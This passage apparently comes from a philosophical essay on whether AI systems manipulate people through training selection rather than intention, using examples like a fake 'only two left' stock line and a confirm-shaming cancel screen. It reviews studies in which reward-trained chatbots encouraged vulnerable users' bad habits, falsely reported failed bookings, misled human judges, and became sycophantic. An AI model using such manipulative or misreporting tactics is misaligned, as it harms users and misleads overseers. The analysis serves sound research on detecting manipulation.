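Pepp and colleagues' condition closely resembles Wright's formula, though they do not present it as a theory of function, and it has the same trouble with cases like Boorse's gas leak. A fault in an office computer might display a false warning that closing the window will delete every file. If the staff are too frightened to close it, it could stay open for years. Their fear would explain why the warning is still there, yet it would be odd to say that the fault manipulates them. As with the leak, the better reply is that the warning never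 competed with any alternatives. One could also reply that the fear doesn't explain why the warning first appeared, but a trained habit can also begin by accident and persist because of its effects.

### Loose talk or a new concept

Adding this condition is the most conservative of three options that Pepp and colleagues consider, since it changes existing definitions only slightly. The second is to treat talk of manipulative machines as loose talk, so that it doesn't much matter whether machines literally manipulate people as long as the description helps us make sense of our dealings with them. The third is to change the concept of manipulation to suit machines better, even if it departs from what people now mean by the word. They tentatively favour the third option because they want a concept that can make sense of machines ranging from Facebook's advertising algorithm to a future superintelligence.

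There is a good case for their preference. Using "manipulative" loosely is harmless in conversation, but a regulator who bans manipulative chatbots has to decide which ones the ban covers. The conservative option has to fit a concept that people developed by thinking about manipulators like Iago, and their judgements about chatbots may be too unsettled to confirm any definition. The Cardiff University essay summarising the chapter takes a more optimistic view of revising the intention-free definition so that it covers algorithms but not Daniel's stranger. In practice the two approaches may end up similar, because a new concept would also have to exclude the stranger.

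### Benefit to the system

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, exclude accidents in a different way. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, produced a faulty mental state such as a false belief, or put the person under pressure by attaching a penalty to refusing. Their definition doesn't require the system to intend any of these effects.

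A chatbot has no welfare, so Kenton and colleagues measure benefit by its training objective. For example, a response benefits the system if it leads to a higher reward. They include the benefit requirement to capture manipulation that the objective systematically encourages and to exclude mistakes. They also think benefit is easier to measure in AI than in animals, because developers choose the objective, while biologists must estimate effects on reproduction.

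But a mistake can also benefit the system. An out-of-date price list might lead a chatbot to tell one customer, wrongly, that a camera's price will go up at midnight. He hurries to buy it, and the sale adds to the chatbot's reward. His false belief produces a response that benefits the system, so this counts as manipulation on the 2021 definition. It doesn't meet Pepp and colleagues' condition, because the tendency of such claims to rush people plays no part in why the chatbot makes this one. If training then reinforced the claim and the chatbot began inventing deadlines for other customers, the later claims would meet both requirements.

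The two approaches can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose training rewards only the approval of paid raters, and the finished chatbot flatters a customer into buying a camera. The purchase doesn't increase anything the objective measures, so it isn't a benefit in the required sense. But the flattery still has a function, because function depends on why a behaviour is there, and the chatbot flatters customers because flattery won the raters' approval.

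Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too broad. It could cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, a story that plays on emotions, or a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about all such influence, even when it helps people. That is sensible for monitoring a system, but a definition meant to separate manipulation from other influence should be narrower.

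### A combined definition

Combining selection with a defective route gives a fuller definition. A trained behaviour has a manipulative function in a certain context if:

1. the behaviour tended to influence people's beliefs, feelings or choices by a defective route; and
2. training kept or strengthened the behaviour, in preference to alternatives, partly because it influenced people by that route.

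The second condition requires selection *for* the defective influence, not merely selection *of* a behaviour that happened to have it. A chatbot might explain cameras well, but in such a confident tone that a few customers feel ashamed of knowing so little. The tone has a manipulative function if customers bought cameras to escape the embarrassment, but training preserved it only as a by-product if they bought them because of the explanations.

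Manipulation occurs only if a behaviour with a manipulative function also influences the person by the defective route. If a customer laughs at the chatbot's flattery and buys nothing, the flattery still has a manipulative function, but it has not manipulated the customer.

The definition doesn't specify which routes are defective. The three reasons that Kenton and colleagues list are a useful start, but people will still disagree about, for example, whether a frightening health warning bypasses deliberation or assists it. Under the definition, that disagreement is about how the behaviour succeeded in training, so nobody has to find out what the machine intended.

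### "Only two left"

Suppose that an online shop trains an assistant by rewarding it for every sale. Nobody tells the assistant to mention stock levels, but it has seen plenty of sales copy, and by the end of training it regularly tells customers that there are "only two left" of a camera. The warehouse has 340. The shop then tries four versions of the page on random groups of 10,000 customers, with these invented results:

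| | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Page hides the stock | 12% buy | 8% buy |
| Page displays the true stock | 8% buy | 8% buy |

When the page hides the stock, the line increases sales from 800 to 1,200, so a third of the 1,200 depend on it. A gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance with 100 customers in each group, but this is very unlikely with 10,000.

The line makes no difference to sales when the page displays the true stock. If it worked by sounding friendly or by drawing attention to the camera, it should still work when customers can see that 340 are in stock. The extra sales therefore seem to depend on customers believing that the camera is about to sell out. If the customers in training were similar and could not see the stock either, then training selected the line because it produced this false belief, which gives the line a manipulative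 function. If the page had displayed the stock throughout training, the line would have earned no more than other replies, so extra sales could not have made it more common.

Another possible explanation of the results is that the line's friendly tone does increase sales, but customers who notice that the line contradicts the stock figure get annoyed and buy less. It would be a coincidence if the two effects cancelled out exactly, but the shop could test this explanation by putting a different friendly remark next to the figure.

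A more important limitation is that the trial measures only the line's current effect. If an engineer had added the line yesterday, the results could be the same, but the line would get its function from the engineer's intention, not from training. To show that training gave it a manipulative function, we also need evidence that replies with the line sold more cameras during training and became more frequent as a result.

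The verdict changes if the line is true and useful. Imagine that the assistant says it only when two cameras really are left, and that customers who want one are glad to know. The results might then be:

| | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Page hides the stock | 12% buy | 8% buy |
| Page displays the true stock | 12% buy | 12% buy |

A true line also makes no difference when the page displays the stock, but this time because the page gives customers the same information. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at how often customers who see the stock buy. If the line is false, they buy as rarely as customers who heard nothing about the stock, and if it is true, they buy as often as customers who heard the line. The true line persists because it gives people a reason to hurry, so its function is to inform them.

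A message can be literally true and still leave out relevant facts, though. There may be two cameras left today and fifty more arriving tomorrow. Customers might buy 12 per cent of the time if they see only today's stock, but 8 per cent of the time if they also see the delivery date. A fair test has to show customers any facts that bear on whether to hurry.

The assistant might also have no access to stock figures and use the line about every product, so that it is occasionally true by luck. If the line sells equally well whether it is true or false, its truth doesn't explain why it persists, and most of its success comes from false beliefs. But if the shop subtracted returned cameras from the reward, and customers who discovered the trick sent theirs back, an assistant with access to the stock figures might learn to use the line only when it was true.

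### Evidence without a training record

Researchers can also test whether a model misleads less when misleading is useless. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple games for points, without telling them to deceive. In the main game, the model chose one of two options and sent the other player a message about its choice. Eleven models misstated their choice significantly more often when the message arrived before the other player chose than when it arrived too late to affect that player's choice.

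In the shop, the question was whether the line affects customers, but here it is whether the models adjust what they say to its likely effect. Such sensitivity suggests that the false messages are not random errors, but it doesn't show how the models acquired it. Training may have rewarded similar bluffs, or the models may have learned about bluffing from human writing. An assistant could also have a manipulative habit without this sensitivity. If it keeps saying "only two left" next to the number 340, the line no longer works, but it still has the function it acquired in training.

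Indirect signs matter because outsiders can rarely examine a company's training records. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) suggest three signs that separate deception from a lucky error. First, a deceptive signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system. Second, it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time. Third, experiments can show that it changes what people believe and do, to the system's advantage. A chatbot that invents an impressive reference once may have made an error that happened to please someone. If it invents references more often as users reward them, selection is a better explanation.

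Of these signs, growing stronger over time is the most useful for identifying a function, because it is evidence of the process that creates one. The survey's formal definition is less helpful. It is meant to avoid assumptions about intention, but it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, and whether a chatbot has beliefs is also disputed.

### Reward, approval or belief?

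The hardest problem for the combined definition is that one history of selection seems to support several functions. The line "only two left" makes a customer falsely believe that stock is low, so he hurries to buy, and the sale raises the reward. Each of these effects helped the line to persist, but the line is manipulative because of the false belief, not because it raises the reward, which honest replies also do.

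Reward is the easiest candidate for a behaviour's function to set aside, because it plays much the same part in training as the number of offspring does in evolution. If we know only that a behaviour persisted because it raised the reward, we know that training selected it, but not which of its effects it was selected for. Artiga and Paternotte likewise define deception by the false representation, not by its benefit to the animal. Citing reward is more informative when no intermediate effect explains the behaviour's success, as when a phrase spreads only because of an error in the reward model.

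Approval is harder to set aside, since it is a real effect on a person. Raters might approve of a compliment because it flatters them, or because they think, on reflection, that a shop should be friendly to its customers. The compliment wins approval by a defective route only in the first case. Developers could test which reason applies by asking people to rate the same compliments when the chatbot gives them to somebody else. If the approval disappears, flattery probably produced it.

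Fagerberg and Garson's rule that only a trait's most proximal effect is its function helps here because it directs attention to the start of the chain. Applied strictly, however, it would make the line's function just to put words on the screen, and the function of a dog's whine just to make a noise. A workable version would count the first effect that distinguishes the line from replies that sold fewer cameras. "Only two left" and "available in black" both appear on the screen, but only the first makes people think that the camera will sell out. This version goes beyond their stated rule but keeps their reason for adopting it, which was to identify what each part contributes.

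Even this version fails when a line has two effects and neither leads to the other. Some customers may believe the line, while others doubt it but feel rushed anyway, and neither effect is more proximal. The simplest answer is that the line has two functions, just as a disguise can both hide an animal from its prey and protect it from predators. Here both routes are defective, so the line is manipulative whichever effect we count as its function. But a compliment might flatter a customer and also tell her, accurately, that she is skilled enough to use an advanced camera. If both effects helped the compliment to persist, it has both a manipulative and an informative function, and how worried we should be depends partly on how much each effect contributed.

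The rule also fits badly when influence builds up over a series of messages. A chatbot that asks a customer every evening whether he is still hesitating may wear him down within a month, though the immediate effect of each message is only to remind him of the camera. Fagerberg and Garson could say that the series has its own function, much as the circulatory system has a function that the heart alone does not. This seems right, but then someone who checks the messages one by one could miss the manipulation.

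The history may not distinguish between two candidate functions. Philosophers have long debated whether a frog's snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things, since nearly all such things were flies where frogs evolved. Similarly, every customer in training who believed that stock was low may also have felt rushed. Displaying the true stock removes both the belief and the rush, so it can't separate them. The shop could promise to hold a camera for each customer for a week, which would remove the rush and leave the belief. But this would show how today's customers respond, and would be evidence about the past only if the customers in training were like them.

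We don't always have to resolve this kind of indeterminacy. If every remaining candidate is a defective influence, the behaviour has a manipulative function even if we can't describe that function exactly. If one candidate is a trick and another is a good reason, we should withhold judgement until we have better evidence.

### Does the system need goals or beliefs?

Some philosophers think an AI system needs something more like a mind to deceive people. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) argues that, to be capable of deception, a system must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this minimum can differ in five ways, including how skilful they are and how much they know about their situation.

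Dung's requirement is less demanding than it sounds. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, explains that Dung attributes goals to a system whenever this helps to explain or predict its behaviour. By this standard, the shop's assistant may well have the goal of selling cameras. Dung also requires the misleading behaviour to occur *because* false beliefs serve the goal, which is close to Pepp and colleagues' condition. The two conditions can still give different results. If an assistant repeats "only two left" even when it can't sell anything, its behaviour may be easier to predict by treating it as following a habit than as pursuing a goal, but the habit could still have a manipulative function.

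Thormann argues that *strategic* deception, a more sophisticated kind, also requires states resembling beliefs and desires. The deceiver must have a belief-like state that a claim is false, a desire-like state that someone else accept it, and a belief-like state that its behaviour will bring this about. These states need not be conscious or belong to a mind. Even a thermostat has very simple ones, since its temperature reading and target setting together determine what it does. But a thermostat can't deceive strategically, because none of its states concern what others believe.

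Thormann argues that definitions without such states confuse deception with error. For example, Mary thinks that Monday is Tuesday because her phone displays the wrong date. When John laughs at her, she shows him the phone to stop him, and he comes to believe her. His false belief serves her goal of not being mocked, so a definition like Dung's seems to count this as deception, though Mary is simply wrong. Thormann notes that Dung would give more weight to beliefs for anyone who has them. Likewise, a chatbot might have learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't. If a user asks for evidence and the chatbot convinces her with a link to a forum, it has made a mistake that may also help it to please her.

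A functional account can classify both cases as errors without mentioning beliefs. People show each other their phones because phones usually give the right date. Chatbots may provide links because links have usually helped people confirm true answers. Neither practice persists because it misleads, though both occasionally do. The chatbot's case would no longer count as an error if training had favoured links to poor sources because users trusted them without opening them. Thormann's objections therefore apply to definitions that consider only a behaviour's effects or usefulness, but not to those that consider why it persists. Thormann also defines the belief-like and desire-like states by their etiological functions, which they can get from training or from a designer. Someone who doubts that training creates functions would therefore have to doubt that it creates these states.

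Thormann is right, however, that function alone does not distinguish a reflex from a strategy. A chatbot may agree with users only because contradicting them led to low ratings, without tracking what they believe. Thormann classes this as conditioned deception, like the opossum's, rather than strategic deception. The distinction matters for safety because a system that tracks people's beliefs can tailor its deception to each person. Thormann proposes looking inside models for states that represent how an answer will affect the listener's beliefs, then checking whether disrupting those states makes the model worse at deceiving. Existing studies have found promising candidates for such states but have not shown that they play this role.

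*Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes misleading outputs that are artefacts of training from those that a model selects as a means to an end. This distinction matters less for manipulative functions, since an artefact of training can exist because it misled people, as the shop assistant's line does.

Requiring the system to disbelieve what it tells people would also leave out an important kind of flattery. Thormann mentions that a model trained to satisfy users might come to have the belief-like state that all their ideas are brilliant, because this state helps it please them. When such a model praises a bad business plan, its praise matches its own assessment, so it is not strategically deceiving anyone. But if training produced that assessment because undeserved praise wins people over, the praise still has a manipulative function.

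## What do experiments show about training that rewards manipulation?

A chatbot may manipulate people even if training did not favour manipulation for its effect on them. To establish that training gave a behaviour a manipulative function, an experiment must show three things. The behaviour must become more common when training rewards it. This must happen because of the behaviour's effect on people, not because it accompanies something else that earns reward. And the behaviour must become rarer, or never appear, when researchers block that effect during training.

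The shop's trial displayed the true stock only after training, so it couldn't show why the assistant had learned to say "only two left". To find that out, the shop would have to train one copy of the assistant on customers who can see the stock and another on customers who can't. If only the second copy came to use the line more often, the customers' false belief would explain why.

### Training on simulated thumbs

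The best-known experiment of this kind is now dated, because it used a small chatbot that Meta released in 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained this chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. Another language model usually played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then repeated the process with fresh conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

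Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and it had already gone through safety training. But the researchers chose four settings in which they expected bad behaviour to pay:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or drinking | Gave appropriate advice | Encouraged the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
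| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Acknowledged the error | Said the booking had gone through, ignored the error or suggested not booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Mostly cautious, with some lapses | Left out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Already agreed with users a good deal | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

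Under reward, the behaviour increased within a few rounds and then increased further. The changes also appeared in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google.

It is harder to say whether the behaviour increased because of its effect on people, and the answer differs between settings. In the therapy setting, the simulated user's instructions included a wish for the chatbot to affirm, for example, a decision to overspend. The chatbot therefore did not have to change the user's mind to get approval for bad advice. The booking setting is closer to manipulation. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the false report avoided this only because they couldn't see that the tool had failed.

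The setting with undecided users comes closest, because the reward depended on the user's choice. A model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's advice. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Leaving out the risks was rewarded because it changed what the simulated user did. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since harmful actions don't reliably make people happier with their adviser.

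### Finding the vulnerable two per cent

Most people who ask for help with a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Some rewarded harmful validation, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The rest were described as independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while advising everyone else properly.

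The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even without reading about gullibility. In one version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned faster from these notes than from notes that mentioned gullibility. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

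These comparisons come closest in the experiment to blocking the effect. The same chatbot went through the same training, and it mostly did not give the harmful advice where that went unrewarded. This rules out training having damaged the model's earlier caution across the board. However, the two groups differed in what they rewarded, not in whether a trick could work on them. A preference for red isn't a weakness, and the chatbot would presumably have learned to recommend vegetables to users who prefer red if those users had rewarded it. The experiment therefore shows selection for approval more clearly than selection for exploiting a weakness.

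Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to notice. Training on user feedback often left scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful advice.

### What the safeguards blocked

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added examples of safe behaviour from public datasets, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The failure makes sense if reward was sustaining the advice, because the extra examples came from other conversations and vulnerable users kept rewarding encouragement.

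The second remedy was a language model judge that removed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one that trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. The judges often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, they removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

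In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded once a judge was in place. Instead, it learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. This was still rewarded, because a customer who no longer wants the flight doesn't complain that the booking failed. When one behaviour replaces another that had the same effect, that effect is a good candidate for the function of both. Developers who block a tactic but keep rewarding its effect should expect training to produce another tactic with the same effect.

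### What simulated users cannot show

The experiment shows that the training method can produce a manipulative tactic if the feedback rewards one. But the users were simulated, with no money to lose or habit to relapse into, so the experiment can't establish whether real people would approve of such advice, how often they would follow it, or whether it would leave them with false beliefs.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give feedback of this kind, since 2 per cent was enough. The reply is partly fair, because people do sometimes reward agreement and can't reward honesty about an error they never see. But the researchers specified the details of the simulated weakness in their instructions, so the experiment can't show which weaknesses a model would learn to exploit if it were trained on real people.

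The simulations were also short, with one or two exchanges per conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly beyond that in the short conversations. They attribute this to their training method. The experiments didn't test whether training produces tactics that wear people down over weeks, such as sending a message every evening.

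### Was there a plan after all?

The researchers also asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting, with 10 per cent vulnerable users, to write private notes before it answered. In one case, a woman with a spending problem asks about a handbag that costs more than her monthly rent. The goal written in the notes is to convince her that the purchase is justified. According to the notes, this will make her feel good about herself and build a dependent relationship in which she relies on the chatbot's approval. The chatbot then tells her to buy the bag.

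Such notes look like the intention that manipulation supposedly requires, but most of them justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when this made no sense. In an extreme test, the chatbot had background information that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. It recommended the drug in 19 of 20 answers, and in one it reversed the doctors' opinion, claiming that he would die *without* the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what we already want to do.

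There are good reasons to doubt that the notes record how the chatbot chose its answer. It had learned to give the harmful advice without writing any notes, so training never rewarded a written plan. The researchers got detailed motives only by asking for the reason behind each reason, which encourages a model to supply them. Writing notes also changed the chatbot's behaviour. In the booking setting, the trained chatbot normally falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded, but when it wrote notes first, it did not mention the error.

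The notes don't rule out a plan either. Training may have strengthened some internal process that works out what a user wants to hear. If so, the tactics it produces could get their function from that process, as with the chameleon's new pattern. It is safer to say that a manipulative function doesn't require a plan than to say that these chatbots had none. The researchers didn't need to settle whether the notes were sincere to tell that reward had shaped the advice.

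### Convincing real people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested trained models on human judges. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with reward models that imitated human judgements. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. A second task was to write short computer programs.

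The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The key measure was how often they accepted a wrong answer:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
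|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The judges put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself halfway through.

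For the questions, the arguments plausibly spread because of their effect on people, since people's approval had shaped the reward models and the arguments then worked on new people. The evidence is indirect, because the judges in the final test had no part in the training. An argument could instead have exploited a quirk of the reward model and convinced readers by coincidence, but it would be odd for that to happen with both reward models.

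The programs are different because no person's belief affected the reward for them, even indirectly. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of the available tests. They had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few easy tests, and their substitute agreed with human judgements nearly as well as people agreed with one another. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed harder ones. The programs had the function of passing simple tests, and misleading the judges was a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy.

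Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for being correct, using the answer key or the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This comes close to blocking the effect, since convincing wrong answers were no longer rewarded. For the questions, however, the new reward did not depend on the arguments, so honest persuasion was no longer rewarded either. The trained model's explanations became generally unconvincing, and many readers said they were unsure. The comparison shows that the misleading arguments depended on a reward for persuading people, but not that the reward had to be for persuading them by bad means.

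### Does approval favour agreement?

Sycophancy is the best-studied candidate for a manipulative habit that human approval produces. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reward makes it grow. They start from a standard idealisation of fine-tuning, in which the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z

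Here π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward, β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Agreement with a user's mistake becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones. When β is small, it is enough to compare their average rewards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time. Agreement gets a reward of 1, correction gets 0, and β is 1. The agreeing replies get a weight of about 2.72, so their share rises to 0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40 per cent. If the rewards were swapped, the share would fall to about 8 per cent. A model that started out agreeing only 1 per cent of the time would reach 2.7 per cent, so the same reward adds far fewer percentage points when the model rarely agrees to begin with.

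Shapira and colleagues tested which case is typical, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

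This is good evidence that sycophancy follows reward, but it doesn't show why the people whose ratings were used to train the reward models liked agreement. Shapira and colleagues mention two explanations. Raters may like a reply because it feels supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and think the reply is correct. Only the first would give agreement the function of flattering people. The researchers conjecture that raters who judge answers to their own questions will favour agreement more than raters who judge answers to other people's. Comparing the two groups would help measure how much of the preference comes from shared mistakes, but the experiment would also need to separate those mistakes from the pleasure of hearing that one is right.

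Human ratings may also favour agreement less than people often suppose. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9 per cent. In a collection from five countries, the difference almost disappeared. Much of the preference for validation concerned true claims, where agreeing is right. But when Chatbot Arena users made unjustified moral claims, the more validating answer won more often, by 23.4 percentage points.

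The same researchers, who worked at Meta, tested whether sycophancy could also come from the written instructions an AI judge follows when deciding what to reward. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, one with a judge that favoured the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases and the second in 36.9 per cent. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 pairs and grew steadily during training. When the researchers picked 20 values at random instead, the direction of the gap varied from value to value.

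No person took part in this training, so pleasing people can't explain the increase. Agreement spread because it satisfied a description of supportiveness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. In that case too, sycophancy may have been a side effect of training for warmth, with no function of its own.

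Sycophancy can increase without new training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory feature, without rewarding sycophancy. The underlying disposition might still come from earlier training, but the increase alone would not be evidence of selection.

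Attempts to reduce sycophancy need similar care. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable penalty for agreement from the reward would stop training from increasing agreement while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested their version. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, warns that models trained to score well on that measure may just hedge or always disagree. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) adds that a model which ignores users' opinions may also ignore their good arguments. If a model also agrees less when the user is right, the training has not targeted flattery specifically.

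### A capacity is not yet a function

In a large human study, Akbulut and colleagues tested one finished model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations about public policy, when the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent did.

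The first figure shows only what the model can do on request. The second is more interesting because nobody asked for the cues. The model might have learned them from human campaign writing, which is full of appeals to fear, or from approval during fine-tuning, or it might have improvised them to reach its goal. Researchers would have to compare versions of the model from different stages of training to choose between these explanations.

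The cues also didn't reliably work. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging another group or casting doubt on people's surroundings was associated with more. This doesn't show that the appeals to fear and guilt backfired, since the model may have used them mainly with people who were already resisting. But we can't assume that a model uses a manipulative phrase because it works.

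Taylor and Bergen blocked the effect of false messages in their games, but only after training, and the games had no human players. They also found that two models with extra training in reasoning bluffed more than closely related versions without it. This hints that training matters, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

### Which requirements has each study met?

| Study | Does it rise under reward? | Is that because of its effect on people? | Does it fall when the effect is blocked in training? |
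|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Only on simulated users | Partly: mostly absent with users who didn't reward it |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Yes | Probably | Partly: a reward for accuracy also removed the payoff for honest persuasion |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Yes | No, automatic tests gave the reward | No human effect to block |
| Shapira and colleagues | Yes, when choosing among replies | Unclear, reward models were the judges | Not tested |
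| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, AI judges | Yes, slightly | No, an AI judge gave the reward | No human effect to block |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not tested | People changed their minds, but not during training | Not tested |
| Taylor and Bergen | Not tested | No human players | Only after training |

The question-answering experiment comes closest to meeting all three requirements, and a fairly small change would bring it closer. Researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings from real readers and give the answer key to only one copy's readers. Those readers could still reward clear, honest explanations, but misleading arguments for wrong answers would no longer fool them. If such arguments became more common only in the copy whose readers had no key, we could conclude that they became more common because they misled people.

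## Can markets and A/B tests produce manipulative tactics that nobody planned?

Selection can also happen outside the model, when a company chooses which version of a product to keep. In an A/B test, the company shows different versions to random groups of users and measures how each group behaves. It keeps the version with the best score, though the test doesn't show why that version won. It can then change the winning version and test again.

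This process meets Garson's requirements more easily than training does. The versions compete for the same visitors and for one permanent place on the site, so keeping one means dropping the others. When the company bases the next versions on the winner, it copies the winner as well as keeping it, so even philosophers who think functions require copying should accept that an A/B-tested page can have a function.

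The metric determines what an A/B test selects for. *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of 141 studies, counted 493 uses of a metric. The metric measured engagement, such as time on a site or number of visits, in 225 of these uses and tracked unwanted effects in only 34.

### Three rounds of a cancellation screen

Suppose a photo-storage service lets customers download their photos for a year after they cancel. Customers who click "cancel" see one last screen. In each round, a program shows each of three versions of this screen to 10,000 customers and counts how many still subscribe a month later. A language model then writes variations on the version that keeps the most subscribers, for use in the next round. The employees look only at the retention figure.

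| Round | Screen | Still subscribed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancel your plan?" | 20% |
| 1 | "Sorry to see you go. Cancel your plan?" | 20.3% |
| 1 | "Your plan backs up your photos. Cancel it?" | **23%** |
| 2 | "Your plan backs up your photos. Cancel it?" | 23% |
| 2 | "Your plan backs up 1,204 photos. Cancel it?" | 24% |
| 2 | "You will lose your photos. Cancel your plan?" | **27%** |
| 3 | The last winner, with buttons "Yes" and "No" | 27% |
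| 3 | The same, with buttons "Cancel" and "Keep my photos" | 28% |
| 3 | The same, with buttons "Delete my memories" and "Keep my photos" | **31%** |

With the final screen, 3,100 of every 10,000 customers who try to leave stay, compared with 2,000 with the original. In Krstić's terms, the employees intended the result, which was that customers stayed, but none of them intended to mislead customers.

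The first winner may just remind people of something useful. The second probably works because customers think their photos are about to vanish. The company could check by repeating the round with a notice about the year of downloads on every screen, much as the camera shop did with its stock figures. If "You will lose your photos" no longer beat the reminder, that wording would have a manipulative function. That function would have appeared in the second round, even though the procedure and metric were the same as in the first.

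A tactic can win a test without having a function. In the first round, the apology did 0.3 percentage points better than the plain question, a difference well within chance even with groups of this size. If the company had kept the apology because of that difference, it would have survived by luck, much as a useless gene can spread in a small population.

### Deceptive designs on real websites

Designers call screens like the last one "dark patterns". *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, credits Harry Brignull with coining the term in 2010 for interface designs that harm users' decision-making. A standard list, which *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) repeats, consists of nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. The button "Delete my memories" is an example of "confirm-shaming", which makes people choose an embarrassing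 or unpleasant label to refuse.

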